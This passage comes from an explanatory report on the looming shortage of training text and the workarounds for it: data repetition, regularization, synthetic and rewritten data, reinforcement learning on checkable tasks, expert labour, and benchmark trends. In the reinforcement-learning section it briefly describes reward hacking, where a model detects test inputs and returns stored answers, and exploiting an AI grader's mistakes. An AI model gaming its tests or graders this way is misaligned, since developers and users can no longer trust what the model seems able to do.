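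Next they trained several models on the same text, each from a different random start, and combined their predictions. Such an ensemble does better than a single model because its members pick up different patterns. The usual recipe would need 3.75 times as much text to match an ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models, and the extrapolated limit was 5.17 times. The usual recipe already repeats its text, so these savings come on top of those from ordinary repetition.

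This approach takes an enormous amount of compute. By the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, 200 million tokens are enough for a model of 10 million parameters. Training a model 140 times that size for eight passes uses about 1,100 times as much compute as training the smaller model for one. Training five of the larger models for 16 passes each, the number Kim's group generally used for ensemble members of this size, uses about 11,000 times as much. The final model can need much less compute to run. The group combined eight models of 300 million parameters, then trained a single new model on a mixture of the original text and text generated by the ensemble. This step, called distillation, kept 83 per cent of the ensemble's improvement in a model an eighth of the ensemble's size.

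Stronger weight decay also helps when compute is limited. In tests by Lovelace and colleagues, a tenfold increase cut the overfitting penalty by about 70 per cent. On 250 million tokens and 10^19 operations, it lowered perplexity from 23.1 to 20.3. Doubling the text, with the customary weight decay and the same compute, lowered perplexity to 18.5. By interpolation, the stronger weight decay helped about as much as having 1.5 times as much text. But strong weight decay made models worse at every compute budget when they saw their data only once, so developers would have little reason to adopt it before they were short of text.

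In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) added a second method to strong weight decay. They hid a random share of the input tokens and trained the model to predict the next token, once from the damaged text and once from the intact text. A model can't rely on recalling an exact passage when part of it is missing. At 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million tokens, this lowered the loss from 3.347 to 3.317. Across datasets of 200 million to 400 million tokens, they estimated that the gain was equivalent to having about 1.3 times as much unique text. Each training step needs two runs through the model, which roughly doubles the compute.

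### Diffusion language models

An ordinary language model reads from left to right, so it gets the same prediction problems each time it trains on a text. A diffusion language model, in its most common form, learns to fill in tokens hidden at random, using the visible text on both sides. The hidden tokens change on each pass, so the same text gives the model new problems. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) used the framework of Muennighoff and colleagues to compare the two kinds of model on repeated data, and found that diffusion models performed better when text was scarce.

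*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) fits scaling laws for diffusion models using over 21,000 data-constrained runs. In a single pass, these models needed two to five times more data than ordinary ones for the same compute, but they could keep improving over far more passes. The paper extrapolates that a 10-billion-parameter model could make about 1,100 passes over a trillion tokens before its loss began to rise. Although the model is small, those passes would take 6.6 × 10^25 operations, more than outside estimates for GPT-4's entire training. The last few hundred passes before that point may also add very little.

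Much of the reported advantage of diffusion models seems to have come from comparing them with poorly regularized ordinary models. When Xu and colleagues trained both kinds of model at 257 million parameters with the usual weight decay, the diffusion model had the lower loss, 3.60 against 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model reached 3.42 and the diffusion model 3.48. Because a diffusion model's measured loss is only an upper bound on its true loss, this small gap doesn't show that the diffusion model was worse. But the results suggest that a developer could get most of the benefit by regularizing an ordinary model properly.

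### Whether the savings would hold at full scale

No one has tested any of these methods at anywhere near the scale of a leading model. DeepSeek trained its V4 models on more than 32 trillion tokens, 20,000 times the largest dataset in Kim's main experiments. Even the 8.7-billion-parameter runs by Muennighoff's group used less than a fifty-thousandth of the compute that Epoch AI estimates for Grok 4. The table below lists each saving, and the last column gives how long it would delay the shortage if it held at full scale while demand for text grew by a factor of 2.4 each year.

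| Method | Text saved at equal error | Extra compute | Largest test of the saving | Delay to the shortage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong weight decay, Lovelace and colleagues | about 1.5 times | none | 2.5 billion parameters, 500 million tokens | 6 months |
| Strong weight decay and larger models, Kim and colleagues | 2.1 times | about 1,100 times a single balanced pass | 1.4 billion parameters, 1.6 billion tokens | 10 months |
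| Ensemble of five, Kim and colleagues | 3.75 times | about 11,000 times a single balanced pass | five models of 1.4 billion parameters, 1.6 billion tokens | 18 months |
| Hidden input tokens, Xu and colleagues | 1.3 times | about double per step | 1.4 billion parameters, 400 million tokens | 4 months |
| Diffusion in place of a well-regularized ordinary model | about none | more passes | 664 million parameters, 100 million tokens | none |

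The delays do not simply add up, because several rows use the same weight decay.

Kaplan and colleagues drew the wrong conclusion from small experiments about how much data to use, partly because of a training setting that seemed harmless in their runs. The laws for repeated data are at least as fragile. Lovelace and colleagues also published a version of their law with four constants for the penalty, which fits their runs almost perfectly. For a trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens, it puts the best number of passes at barely more than one with customary weight decay and about eight with strong weight decay. Those results are too far apart to support a forecast, and Lovelace and colleagues say they cannot confirm their exponents at the scales used in practice.

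Kim and colleagues repeated their experiments at 200, 400, 800 and 1,600 million tokens and fitted a curve for each recipe. All the curves fell at nearly the same rate towards nearly the same floor, between 1.89 and 1.96. If the rates and floors are equal, the saving is a constant factor at any scale. But Kim and colleagues call the curves noisy, and four datasets spanning a factor of eight are weak evidence about one 20,000 times larger. Xu and colleagues, who also used strongly regularized models and text from the same web corpus, fitted a different law and got a floor of 0.31. Their law also matched Kim's own runs more closely than the standard one did, with a typical error of 0.008 compared with 0.040.

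There is better evidence that at least some of the saving would survive. The gain from hiding input tokens grew with model size, from 0.006 at 72 million parameters to about 0.03 in the two largest models. Kim's group also tried repetition and ensembles when further training Llama 3.2 3B, a finished model from Meta, on mathematical text. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6 per cent on three mathematics tests when combined, against 39.2 per cent for a single model trained on the full 73 billion. That is a large saving in data, but the result covers one narrow subject and compares eight models with one.

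Chai and Xiong found that the harm from repetition depends on the number of unique tokens per parameter. This is also some reassurance that results from small models apply to large ones, because the ratio can be the same in both. It supports the results for the first few passes more than it supports Kim's. Kim's largest models had seven parameters for every unique token, whereas a developer following the rule of 20 has one parameter for every 20 tokens. The large savings in Kim's results come from a kind of training that no leading developer could afford when text first ran short.

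### The price of a shortage

A developer with 102 trillion usable tokens can get the effect of about 380 trillion by training on them four times, which takes 7 per cent more compute than training once on 380 trillion fresh tokens. The projected date of 2028 already includes this gain. If regularization kept overfitting in check, going to 16 passes would cover another 14 months of growth in demand, and by the end of that period the extra compute would have risen to about 50 per cent.

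After that, the compute required rises steeply. Training a single model for eight passes over 102 trillion tokens, with Kim's ratio of parameters to text, would take about 3.5 × 10^30 operations, or 7,000 times the estimate for Grok 4. If the largest training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would reach that size around the end of 2030, and the size needed for an ensemble of five such models in 2032.

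The argument's second premise, that repetition does not make up the difference, is therefore right about the long run but wrong about the first years of a shortage. Every method tested so far multiplies the useful text by a limited factor, which growing demand would eventually exceed. But a developer that ran out of fresh text could still improve its models. Each further improvement would require more compute, so the developer's pace would depend on how much more it could get.

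## Data made by models, experts and practice tasks

A developer that has run out of fresh text, and has trained on the old text as many times as is useful, can have new training data made. The argument's third premise is that no data made this way is good enough. A language model can generate as much text as anyone will pay for, but its information about the world comes from its own training data, so its text can't add any that it hadn't already learned. At best, the new text can spell out what the old text implied or put it in a form that is easier to learn from. Anything further has to come from outside the model, for instance from a specialist, an experiment or a program that checks answers.

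### Model collapse

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known warning about synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written or rewritten. It describes how models degrade when each generation trains on the output of the one before, which the paper calls model collapse. The models first lose the rare material in the original data, and later their output has little variety and little resemblance to what people wrote.

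The main cause is sampling. Suppose that one in a million sentences of human text mentions a certain rare disease, and that a model reproduces this rate exactly. If it writes a million sentences, the chance that none of them mentions the disease is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 37 per cent.

A model trained only on those sentences can't learn that the disease exists, and neither can its successors. Each generation may lose more of the rare information that remains. Shumailov and colleagues proved that, in the simplest case, this process ends with a model that produces a single output over and over. Errors also build up because a model may be too limited to represent its data and because training procedures have their own biases.

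Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia articles, then had it continue every 64-token passage with 64 tokens of its own. They trained the next model on those continuations and repeated the process for later generations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with text about cathedrals and revival architecture, while the fifth-generation model wrote about something translated into more than 100 languages. Performance dropped clearly when later generations were trained on none of the original articles, but only slightly when each generation's training data included a random tenth of them.

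The experiment probably exaggerates the speed of the loss. The researchers generated text by searching for the most likely continuation, which discards unusual wording before sampling has any effect. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) also pointed out in *Position* that in an earlier version of the experiment, the error rose at first and then settled at 12.5 to 50 per cent above the first model's, which is a serious loss but not a runaway decline.

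### Adding synthetic text without discarding the human text

Developers keep their human-written text when they acquire new data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, tested whether keeping it makes a difference. They trained sequences of language models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a 470-million-token collection of simple children's stories. Each model then wrote a new collection of the same size. Error rose from one generation to the next when the new stories replaced the old ones, but when the researchers added the new stories to the old ones, error stayed level or fell at every model size.

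They explained the difference with a much simpler model, which fits a straight-line relationship to noisy points. Call the squared error of the first fit 1. If each generation trains only on the output of the last, every fit adds another 1, so the error after n generations is n. If the data accumulate, the newest batch makes up only 1/i of the dataset in generation i. Its random errors therefore move the fit only 1/i as far, and they add 1/i² to the squared error. The total is

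1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²,

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The researchers also considered a dataset that grows just as fast but contains only the latest model's output. Each generation then adds 1/i, and the error keeps growing, though slowly.

| Generations | Replace the data | Replace with a growing dataset | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.55 |
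| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.63 |

So a developer that keeps its human text can avoid a spiral. But the error in the last column still ends up higher than after training on real data alone, so the extra synthetic data did not help in this model. In the group's experiments with images of faces, error also rose slowly when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces. The language result is limited because the TinyStories data contained little rare material to lose. OpenAI's models had written the stories in a vocabulary suited to small children.

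Theorists have since reached conclusions that seem to conflict. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) finds that mixing in real data does not generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks almost to zero, and that larger models degrade more when the synthetic data differ greatly from the real data. *When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data can prevent collapse even as the real share approaches zero, provided that some standard statistical assumptions hold and each generation has enough samples. It also constructs artificial cases, outside those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast.

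Much of the disagreement is over how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions in 28 papers. Under one, any rise in error counts as collapse, while under another the error has to grow without limit. Keeping the human text prevents the second kind but may not prevent the first. Neither definition settles the third premise, which depends on how much a synthetic token lowers the loss compared with a fresh one. Schaeffer and colleagues think the well-known disaster scenarios are easy to avoid, but they still regard the disappearance of rare material as a real danger.

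### Rewriting human text

Developers usually make synthetic training text by giving a model a human document and asking for a new version, perhaps in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers, rather than by asking it to write from nothing. Only the wording of the new version is synthetic, because the facts come from the human document.

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on various mixtures of web and synthetic text. On large datasets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than web text alone. Training only on rewritten text was no faster than training on web text. Training only on textbooks that a model had generated from a few keywords did notably worse. The comparison overstates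 the benefit of rewriting, however, because the ordinary text came from Common Crawl without quality filtering. Some of the gain may come from cleaning up bad pages, and developers already get much of that benefit by discarding them.

In October 2026 Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, published a scaling law that also counts the cost of the rewriting:

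L = A/N^a + B/D^b + E(R) + F(R, D, T)

The first two terms are the familiar penalties for limited model size and limited training tokens. R is the share of training tokens that are rewrites, and T is the amount of human text available. The floor E now depends on R, because a model trained mostly on rewrites has learned from text unlike the text on which researchers test it. F is a penalty for repeating the human text, adapted from the law of Lovelace and colleagues. The compute for the whole project is

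C = 6 × N × D + 4 × M × R × D,

where M is the number of parameters in the rewriting model. The second term covers reading each original and writing the new version. If the rewriter is as large as the model in training, a rewritten token costs two-thirds more than a human one. If it is a tenth of the size, the extra cost is about 7 per cent.

Roberts and colleagues first tested the case in which human text and rewrites by SmolLM2, an existing 1.7-billion-parameter model, were both plentiful. The best share of rewrites in the training data rose from under 10 per cent at 3 × 10^18 operations to 32 per cent at 10^22. They then trained a 22-billion-parameter model on data containing 32 per cent rewrites, and its loss came within 1.1 per cent of the forecast. On a broad collection of texts it scored 0.983 bits per byte, a measure of prediction error, against 1.061 for a model trained without rewrites.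 SmolLM2, trained with about ten times as much compute, scored 0.972, but the new model beat it on 10 of the 16 sources in the collection, so a rewriter's ability does not strictly limit the models that learn from it.

The gain was very uneven, though. Error on Wikipedia text fell by only about 1 per cent, and error on one large sample of English web pages didn't fall at all. A third of the average improvement came from a single set of programs in 100 programming languages. SmolLM2 had trained on collections of code that the human text in the experiment mostly lacked, so some of the benefit of its rewrites came from this outside data. A leading developer in a worldwide shortage would have no such outside source.

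The group's second experiment fits that situation better. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of human text and trained their own rewriter on it, with the same number of parameters as the final model. To teach it to follow instructions, they used a stronger outside model's rewrites of only 1,000 documents. With human text alone, the loss rose once they used more compute than three passes over it required. Adding rewrites gave a lower loss than the best run on human text alone at all four model sizes, up to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the best share of rewrites rose from 13 per cent with enough compute for three passes to 71 per cent with enough for 24. By the compute formula, the latter run used about 58 billion tokens of rewrites, or nearly a dozen versions of every document, and just under five passes over the originals. Returns were shrinking by then, with the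 increase from 21 to 24 passes' worth of compute lowering the best loss by about 0.4 per cent.

A model can learn from a rewriter that knows no more than the text it is rewriting, probably because new wording prevents the model from memorising exact passages, so it has to learn something more general. If so, rewriting has some of the same effect as strong weight decay, and its advantage might shrink in a comparison with properly regularized models, as the advantage of diffusion models did. Rewrites also helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a different human dataset. They used 5 billion tokens, and the indexed web has about 20,000 times as much usable text.

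Compute would not prevent developers from rewriting their training text with models. Kang and colleagues found that rewriters with more than about 8 billion parameters did not necessarily produce better training text. Rewriting all 102 trillion usable tokens once with a model of that size would take about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, less than 1 per cent of the estimate for Grok 4. A developer could easily produce a dozen versions of every page, though nobody has measured how much the twelfth would add at that scale.

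### Writing out the reasoning

Some human text leaves out most of the reasoning a reader needs. One web document in *Thinking Augmented Pre-Training* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is a single sentence stating that 890 is the largest positive integer n for which n³ + 100 is divisible by n + 10. A model can memorise the number from that sentence but can't learn how to find it. Wang and colleagues had a language model write out what an expert might think about each document, then added this text to the end. For this document, the model wrote 1,054 tokens of working. Dividing n³ + 100 by n + 10 leaves a remainder of −900, so n + 10 must divide 900, and the largest n is 890.

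To imitate a shortage, they used only 10 billion tokens of human text and trained two 8-billion-parameter models for 40 billion tokens each. One model made about four passes over the human text, while the other made about one pass over the same text with reasoning added.

| Test | Text repeated | Reasoning added |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8k (school mathematics) | 6.7 | 30.5 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 4.8 | 12.9 |
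| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 53.6 | 70.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 12.8 | 33.7 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 5.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 16.6 | 32.6 |

The average nearly doubled, but these figures overstate what the model learned about the subjects. MMLU questions have four choices, so guessing would score 25. The first model scored 12.8 because it often failed to give an answer the marking program could read, which counted as wrong. The reasoning text was full of worked answers, so it may have taught the second model how to give a readable answer as well as how to solve the question.

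The shortage was also partly artificial, because an outside model, Qwen3-8B, wrote the reasoning. Alibaba had trained the Qwen3 family on up to 36 trillion tokens, so the reasoning could carry over knowledge from thousands of times more text than this experiment allowed. But in another experiment, the group gave finished models further training of this kind, and reasoning from a 1.5-billion-parameter model worked slightly better on most tests than reasoning from a 7-billion-parameter one. That would be surprising if the benefit came mainly from the knowledge stored in the model that wrote the reasoning.

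When human text was plentiful, the method reached the same average score using a third of the training tokens. If a threefold saving held at full scale, it would delay the shortage by about 15 months. Generating enough data for 100 billion training tokens took about 20,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is $400,000 per trillion tokens. By comparison, Google pays roughly $100 million a year per trillion tokens for Reddit's data.

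Adding more of the same synthetic text eventually stops helping. In *Scaling Laws of Synthetic Data for Language Models*, Qin, Dong and colleagues (2025) took mathematical web pages, recombined their concepts into new problems, and had models write the solutions. They trained existing models on up to 4.5 billion tokens of this text, fitted a curve to the results and extended it to larger amounts. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the predicted score on MATH is 73.2 per cent after 10 billion tokens, 81.6 per cent after 300 billion and 83.2 per cent after 4 trillion. The exact point where gains level off, near 300 billion tokens, is unreliable because it is 67 times the size of the largest run. Still, some plateau is likely when the source documents and the models that rewrite them stay the same.

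Checking a model's output is one way to add information that the model lacked. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (2026) cites experiments in which training on the checked part of a synthetic dataset worked much better than training on unchecked synthetic data and, in some settings, better than training on the full human-written dataset. The check only has to separate right answers from wrong ones, which is often far easier than solving the problem.

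### Practice on tasks with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks checks the model's answers during training. In one simple exercise, the model must write a program that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. The developer has hidden tests, including the list 5, 5, 4, for which the correct answer is 4. The model writes eight programs, which differ slightly because it picks its tokens partly at random. A separate computer runs them all. Two pass every test, and six fail, including one that sorts the list and returns the second entry, which is 5.

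Each of the two passing programs gets a reward of 1 and each of the six failing programs gets 0, so the average is 0.25. The training procedure subtracts this average from each reward, giving the passing programs a score of +0.75 and the failing ones −0.25. It then adjusts the model's parameters in proportion to these scores, so that the tokens in the passing programs become more probable and those in the failing ones less probable. The developer moves on to the next problem and later returns to this one with a slightly better model, which writes eight new programs.

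A person had to write the exercise and the tests, but nobody had to write a solution. That is why this kind of data grows with compute. With 100,000 problems, 64 attempts at each and 10,000 tokens per attempt, one round produces 64 billion tokens, and the next round produces 64 billion different ones. Extra compute also brings harder problems within reach. The model learns nothing from a problem if all its attempts succeed or all fail, because every score then equals the average. If it succeeds with probability p and makes k attempts, the chance of a mixed result is

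1 − p^k − (1 − p)^k.

If a model solves a problem 1 per cent of the time, eight attempts will include both successes and failures in 8 per cent of cases, and 64 attempts will do so in 47 per cent.

The tokens a model generates while attempting practice tasks provide less training signal than the same number of tokens of fresh text. Pretraining corrects the model on every token, while a program of several thousand tokens gets only a single pass or fail, which is at most one bit of information. The method also works only if the model already succeeds some of the time, so it builds on pretraining and can't fully replace it. Once the model always passes a problem, that problem is no longer useful for training, and the developer needs harder ones.

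The tests can also be misleading. A program might detect the test inputs and return stored answers. The procedure would reward this just as it rewards a genuine solution, making the trick more common.

*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), says that later training stages, often made up of synthetic reinforcement-learning tasks and carefully selected data, have begun to use as much compute as pretraining, or more. It compares the potential of this approach to that of AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that became superhuman at chess and Go by playing itself. The report leaves open whether a lack of data will prove a fundamental limit. It says that if progress comes mainly from scaling, developers may be able to scale up data generation along with compute, and a shortage would then slow progress without stopping it. DeepMind has a stake in that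 being true, and board games are an especially favourable case because the rules determine the result of every game automatically and without error.

No program can check whether an essay on the causes of a war is sound, or whether a company should buy its rival. A developer can pay people to grade the model's answers, which is slow. It can have another model grade them against a list of criteria, which is cheap. But the grader makes consistent mistakes, and the model being trained learns to exploit them. Or the developer can wait to see how the advice turns out, which may take years and depends partly on luck. Genewein and colleagues call this the evaluation problem and consider it unsolved for general abilities, especially those beyond the abilities of the human judges.

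### Experts and the environments they build

Many of the harder tasks come from paid specialists. Companies such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor recruit doctors, lawyers, programmers and scientists to write problems, reference answers and marking criteria for AI developers. Other firms build training environments, which are simulated workplaces where a model can practise longer jobs. An environment might contain a copy of an online shop, a request to refund a particular customer, and a program that later checks in the shop's records whether the right customer got the right amount.

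Reuters reported in July 2025 that Surge AI had taken in more than $1 billion in revenue the year before, and Scale AI $870 million. Meta had just paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI. In September 2025 TechCrunch, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic's leaders had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That October, investors valued Mercor at $10 billion, and the company said it was paying contractors more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of more than $85 an hour.

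At $85 an hour, $1 billion buys about 11.8 million hours of work, or nearly 6,000 people working full-time for a year. If each wrote 500 words an hour, they would produce about 7 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the usable text on the indexed web, so expert writing could not replace web text as training data. But if the same people wrote practice tasks, spending ten hours on each, they would make 1.2 million. A model that attempted each task 64 times, using 10,000 tokens per attempt, would generate about 750 billion tokens per round. This explains why developers pay experts for tasks and checks more than for prose.

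The supply of practice tasks still depends on skilled labour. Doubling the number of tasks takes twice as many hours from experts who have other work. As models improve, fewer people can set a problem that a model fails and then judge its answer reliably, and those people charge more. Models can save some of this labour by drafting new tasks, but a person still has to make sure that each task makes sense and that the method for checking answers is correct, unless another program can do so.

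### Pictures, private records and conversations

Video is the largest unused store of data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that it holds roughly a quadrillion text-equivalent tokens, compared with about 300 trillion in the web's images. Video would delay the shortage by about three years if all of it were as useful for training as text, and by 11 months if a tenth of it were.

Even a tenth may be too high, because most of the information in a video describes light and movement. That may matter a great deal for robots, but it is unclear how much it helps a model draft a contract. The speech is more obviously useful, but even if people talked through all of the footage, the transcripts would come to only about 150 trillion tokens. If a fifth of that was good enough, it would delay the shortage by three to four months. Genewein and colleagues expect pictures, sound and especially video to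 last longer than text, but they note the argument that people alone can't produce these fast enough either.

Private messages would add far more text, but Villalobos and colleagues doubted that developers could use them because of problems with privacy and quality. Company records are close to what models need to learn work that depends on judgement. The web mostly shows finished work, while a firm's files also contain rejected drafts, corrections and the reasons for them, and sometimes whether the plan succeeded. But firms have strong reasons to keep these records from competitors, so a developer would probably need a separate contract with each firm and have to accept limits on how it used the records.

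AI companies also collect text from their own customers. Axios reported in July 2025 that people were sending ChatGPT 2.5 billion prompts a day. At an assumed 50 tokens each, that is about 46 trillion tokens a year, nearly half the usable text on the indexed web. Many prompts are short or repetitive, or contain pasted text that the company already has. If a fifth were useful, a year's worth would delay the shortage by about five weeks. Prompts may be more valuable as feedback, since a user who corrects an answer or keeps the code a model wrote has checked the model's work for free. Shumailov and colleagues expected records of real human interactions with models to become more valuable as synthetic text filled the web. Customers may object to this use of their data, and when Anthropic changed its terms in August 2025 to allow training on consumers' conversations, it had to let them opt out.

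### Where substitutes work and where they don't

How well these substitutes work depends mostly on how quickly and reliably someone can tell a good result from a bad one.

| Subject | Check | Time for one check | Main limit on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and code | Proof checker or tests | Seconds to minutes | Hard problems with sound checks |
| Science needing laboratories | Experiment | Days to months | Laboratory time and equipment |
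| Judgement-heavy work | Expert opinion or eventual outcome | Hours to years | Skilled labour, and disagreement among experts |

The third premise is weakest in mathematics and programming. In the second experiment by Roberts and colleagues, where the rewriting model was trained only on the 5 billion tokens of human text, rewrites improved the largest model's predictions in both subjects at every compute budget. On general question-answering, human text alone was better until the budget exceeded the compute needed for six passes. Reinforcement learning adds to the advantage in mathematics and programming, because tests and proof checkers can check answers at almost no cost. A developer short of text could keep improving its models in these subjects as long as it could find hard enough problems.

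Models can practise the mathematics and programming used in laboratory science, and where a good simulator exists, more compute produces more practice. Elsewhere, the pace depends on physical experiments. Genewein and colleagues point to chemical reactions that take a fixed time and to organisms too complex to simulate precisely. If an experiment requires cells to grow for three weeks, a laboratory can complete about 17 rounds a year. It can pay to run more experiments in parallel, but each round can start only after the previous one ends. The premise that a data shortage could delay advanced AI therefore holds here for whatever nobody has yet measured, although more web text wouldn't supply those measurements.

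The premise of a data shortage is strongest for rare facts and for work that rests on judgement, such as management, diplomacy or literary editing. Work that rests on judgement has no automatic check, and each human check is expensive. Collapsing models lose rare facts first, and rewriting existing text cannot recover a fact that nobody wrote down. A model might still carry over habits from mathematics and code, such as checking its own work, which would weaken the premise here too. The gains on general exam questions in the experiment by Wang and colleagues are consistent with this, but their training data included ordinary educational text as well as mathematics, and part of the gain may have come from formatting.

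How much a data shortage could delay a predicted date depends on what the AI is predicted to do. Developers can make their own data most easily in software engineering, which helps them build an AI that can replace software engineers. An AI that can do nearly every kind of skilled work also has to learn subjects in which developers can't easily make data.

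## Whether progress slowed as fresh text became scarce

The argument's fourth premise is that AI capabilities will advance more slowly than they would have with unlimited text. By late 2024, some people inside the leading laboratories thought this slowdown had already begun, and results since then allow an early test. The world had not yet run out of text, since the largest dataset any developer has disclosed is less than a tenth of the effective stock. But a single developer can reach only part of that stock and could have faced a shortage sooner.

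### Signs that would point to data

Returns from larger training runs shrink even when text is unlimited, so a disappointing return alone is not evidence of a data shortage. Under the scaling law with corrected constants, halving the parts of the loss due to limited model size and limited data requires a model 7.3 times larger and a dataset 6.7 times larger, or about 49 times the compute. Evidence of a shortage would be a large run that fell short of the law's forecast because the developer had enlarged the model without enough new text. Even then, the shortfall might be modest. A developer that used 100 times Chinchilla's compute with no new text would still get about three-quarters of the reduction in loss that fresh text would have allowed.

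A data shortage should slow progress least in mathematics and programming, where developers can make up for missing text by training models on tasks with checkable answers. The slowdown should be greatest in work that depends on judgement and in knowledge of rare facts. A chip shortage would slow progress in every subject, because training on checkable tasks also requires compute.

### The disappointments of 2024 and 2025

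In November 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a much smaller advance on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3, and that some employees did not find it reliably better at coding. Days later, Bloomberg reported that Google's next Gemini model was falling short of the company's hopes and that Anthropic's largest model was behind schedule. Sutskever told Reuters the same month that gains from scaling up pretraining had levelled off.

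These reports are more directly about data than anything that came later, because both The Information and Bloomberg gave a shortage of new high-quality text as one of the causes. But they relied mainly on unnamed insiders and published no measurements. Under the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with ten times GPT-4's compute needs only about three times as much text, which would be no more than about a tenth of the effective stock. So if OpenAI was short of text, the shortage was in what it had already collected and judged good enough, not in the total supply.

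OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI analyst Josh You says he believes OpenAI found the model worse at coding than a smaller one from Anthropic and regarded this as a disaster. Its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, was less disappointing. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, above the earlier record for models of its kind but below the 142.7 of o1, a reasoning model OpenAI had released ten weeks before. Reasoning models learn, largely through reinforcement learning, to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 therefore looked poor partly because a cheaper method had just produced a higher-scoring model.

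*Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, a post by the blogger tmychow, fitted a trend to eight Llama 3 models that Meta released in 2024, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Extended to a model with ten times GPT-4's pretraining compute, the trend predicted benchmark results equal to GPT-4.5's or slightly worse. This counts against a collapse in returns from larger training runs, but it doesn't show that OpenAI had enough text. Training methods had improved in the two years since GPT-4, which probably explains some of GPT-4.5's gain. Meta had also trained all eight Llama models on roughly 9 to 16 trillion tokens, so the trend mostly reflects the effect of enlarging the model while hardly changing the amount of data, and a model short of text could have matched it.

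OpenAI's release of GPT-5 in August 2025 revived the worry. Frank Landymore, in *Experts Concerned That AI Progress Could Be Speeding Toward a Sudden Wall*, called the launch disappointing, with only marginal gains on benchmarks, and wrote that many fans found the model worse to talk to. The size of the gain depends on which earlier model is used for comparison. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index, 21 points above GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's usual model, but only 2.5 above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 2.3 points every two months, so GPT-5's gain over o3-pro was in line with the trend.

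GPT-5 was also a poor test of whether larger training runs still help, because it was probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI estimates in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that this broke a pattern in which each new GPT used about 100 times the compute of the one before. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for all the later stages of training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways of using reinforcement learning that made tripling the compute for later stages at least as useful as tripling the compute for pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model given $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new later training performs as well as one given $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of the older later training. OpenAI could have used the new methods on GPT-4.5, but it was under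 pressure from competitors and lacked the time or the compute for experiments, and perhaps the right data.

This account explains OpenAI's choice without a shortage of text. A developer will spend its next dollar on the later stages if they are cheap and productive, however much unused text it has. But a shortage would have pushed OpenAI in the same direction, so we can't tell from the choice alone which cause was responsible. Epoch AI expected the change to be temporary and thought GPT-6 would probably need more compute than GPT-4.5. It said this forecast could be wrong for several reasons, including limits on good pretraining text and on practice environments.

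### Faster progress on benchmarks

The index did not rise more slowly after the reports of 2024. Epoch AI estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so the index can compare models that took different tests. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Every model in the table below except GPT-4.5 had the highest score so far when it came out.

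| Model | Release | Index | Reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | no |
| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | no |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | no |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | yes |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 137.6 | no |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | yes |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | yes |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | yes |

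In an analysis of data up to December 2025, Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. From GPT-5 to Claude Fable 5, it rose by 15 points a year.

Models without reasoning offer the closest look at what pretraining contributes. Their best score barely moved in the year after GPT-4, then rose 11 points between Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4.5. These models, which depended most on text, were therefore improving faster around the time of the slowdown reports than the year before. Some of that gain came from better filtering and better training after pretraining, and the scores are uncertain by several points. Epoch AI's series of record-setting models without reasoning ends with GPT-4.5, so it doesn't show what pretraining has added since.

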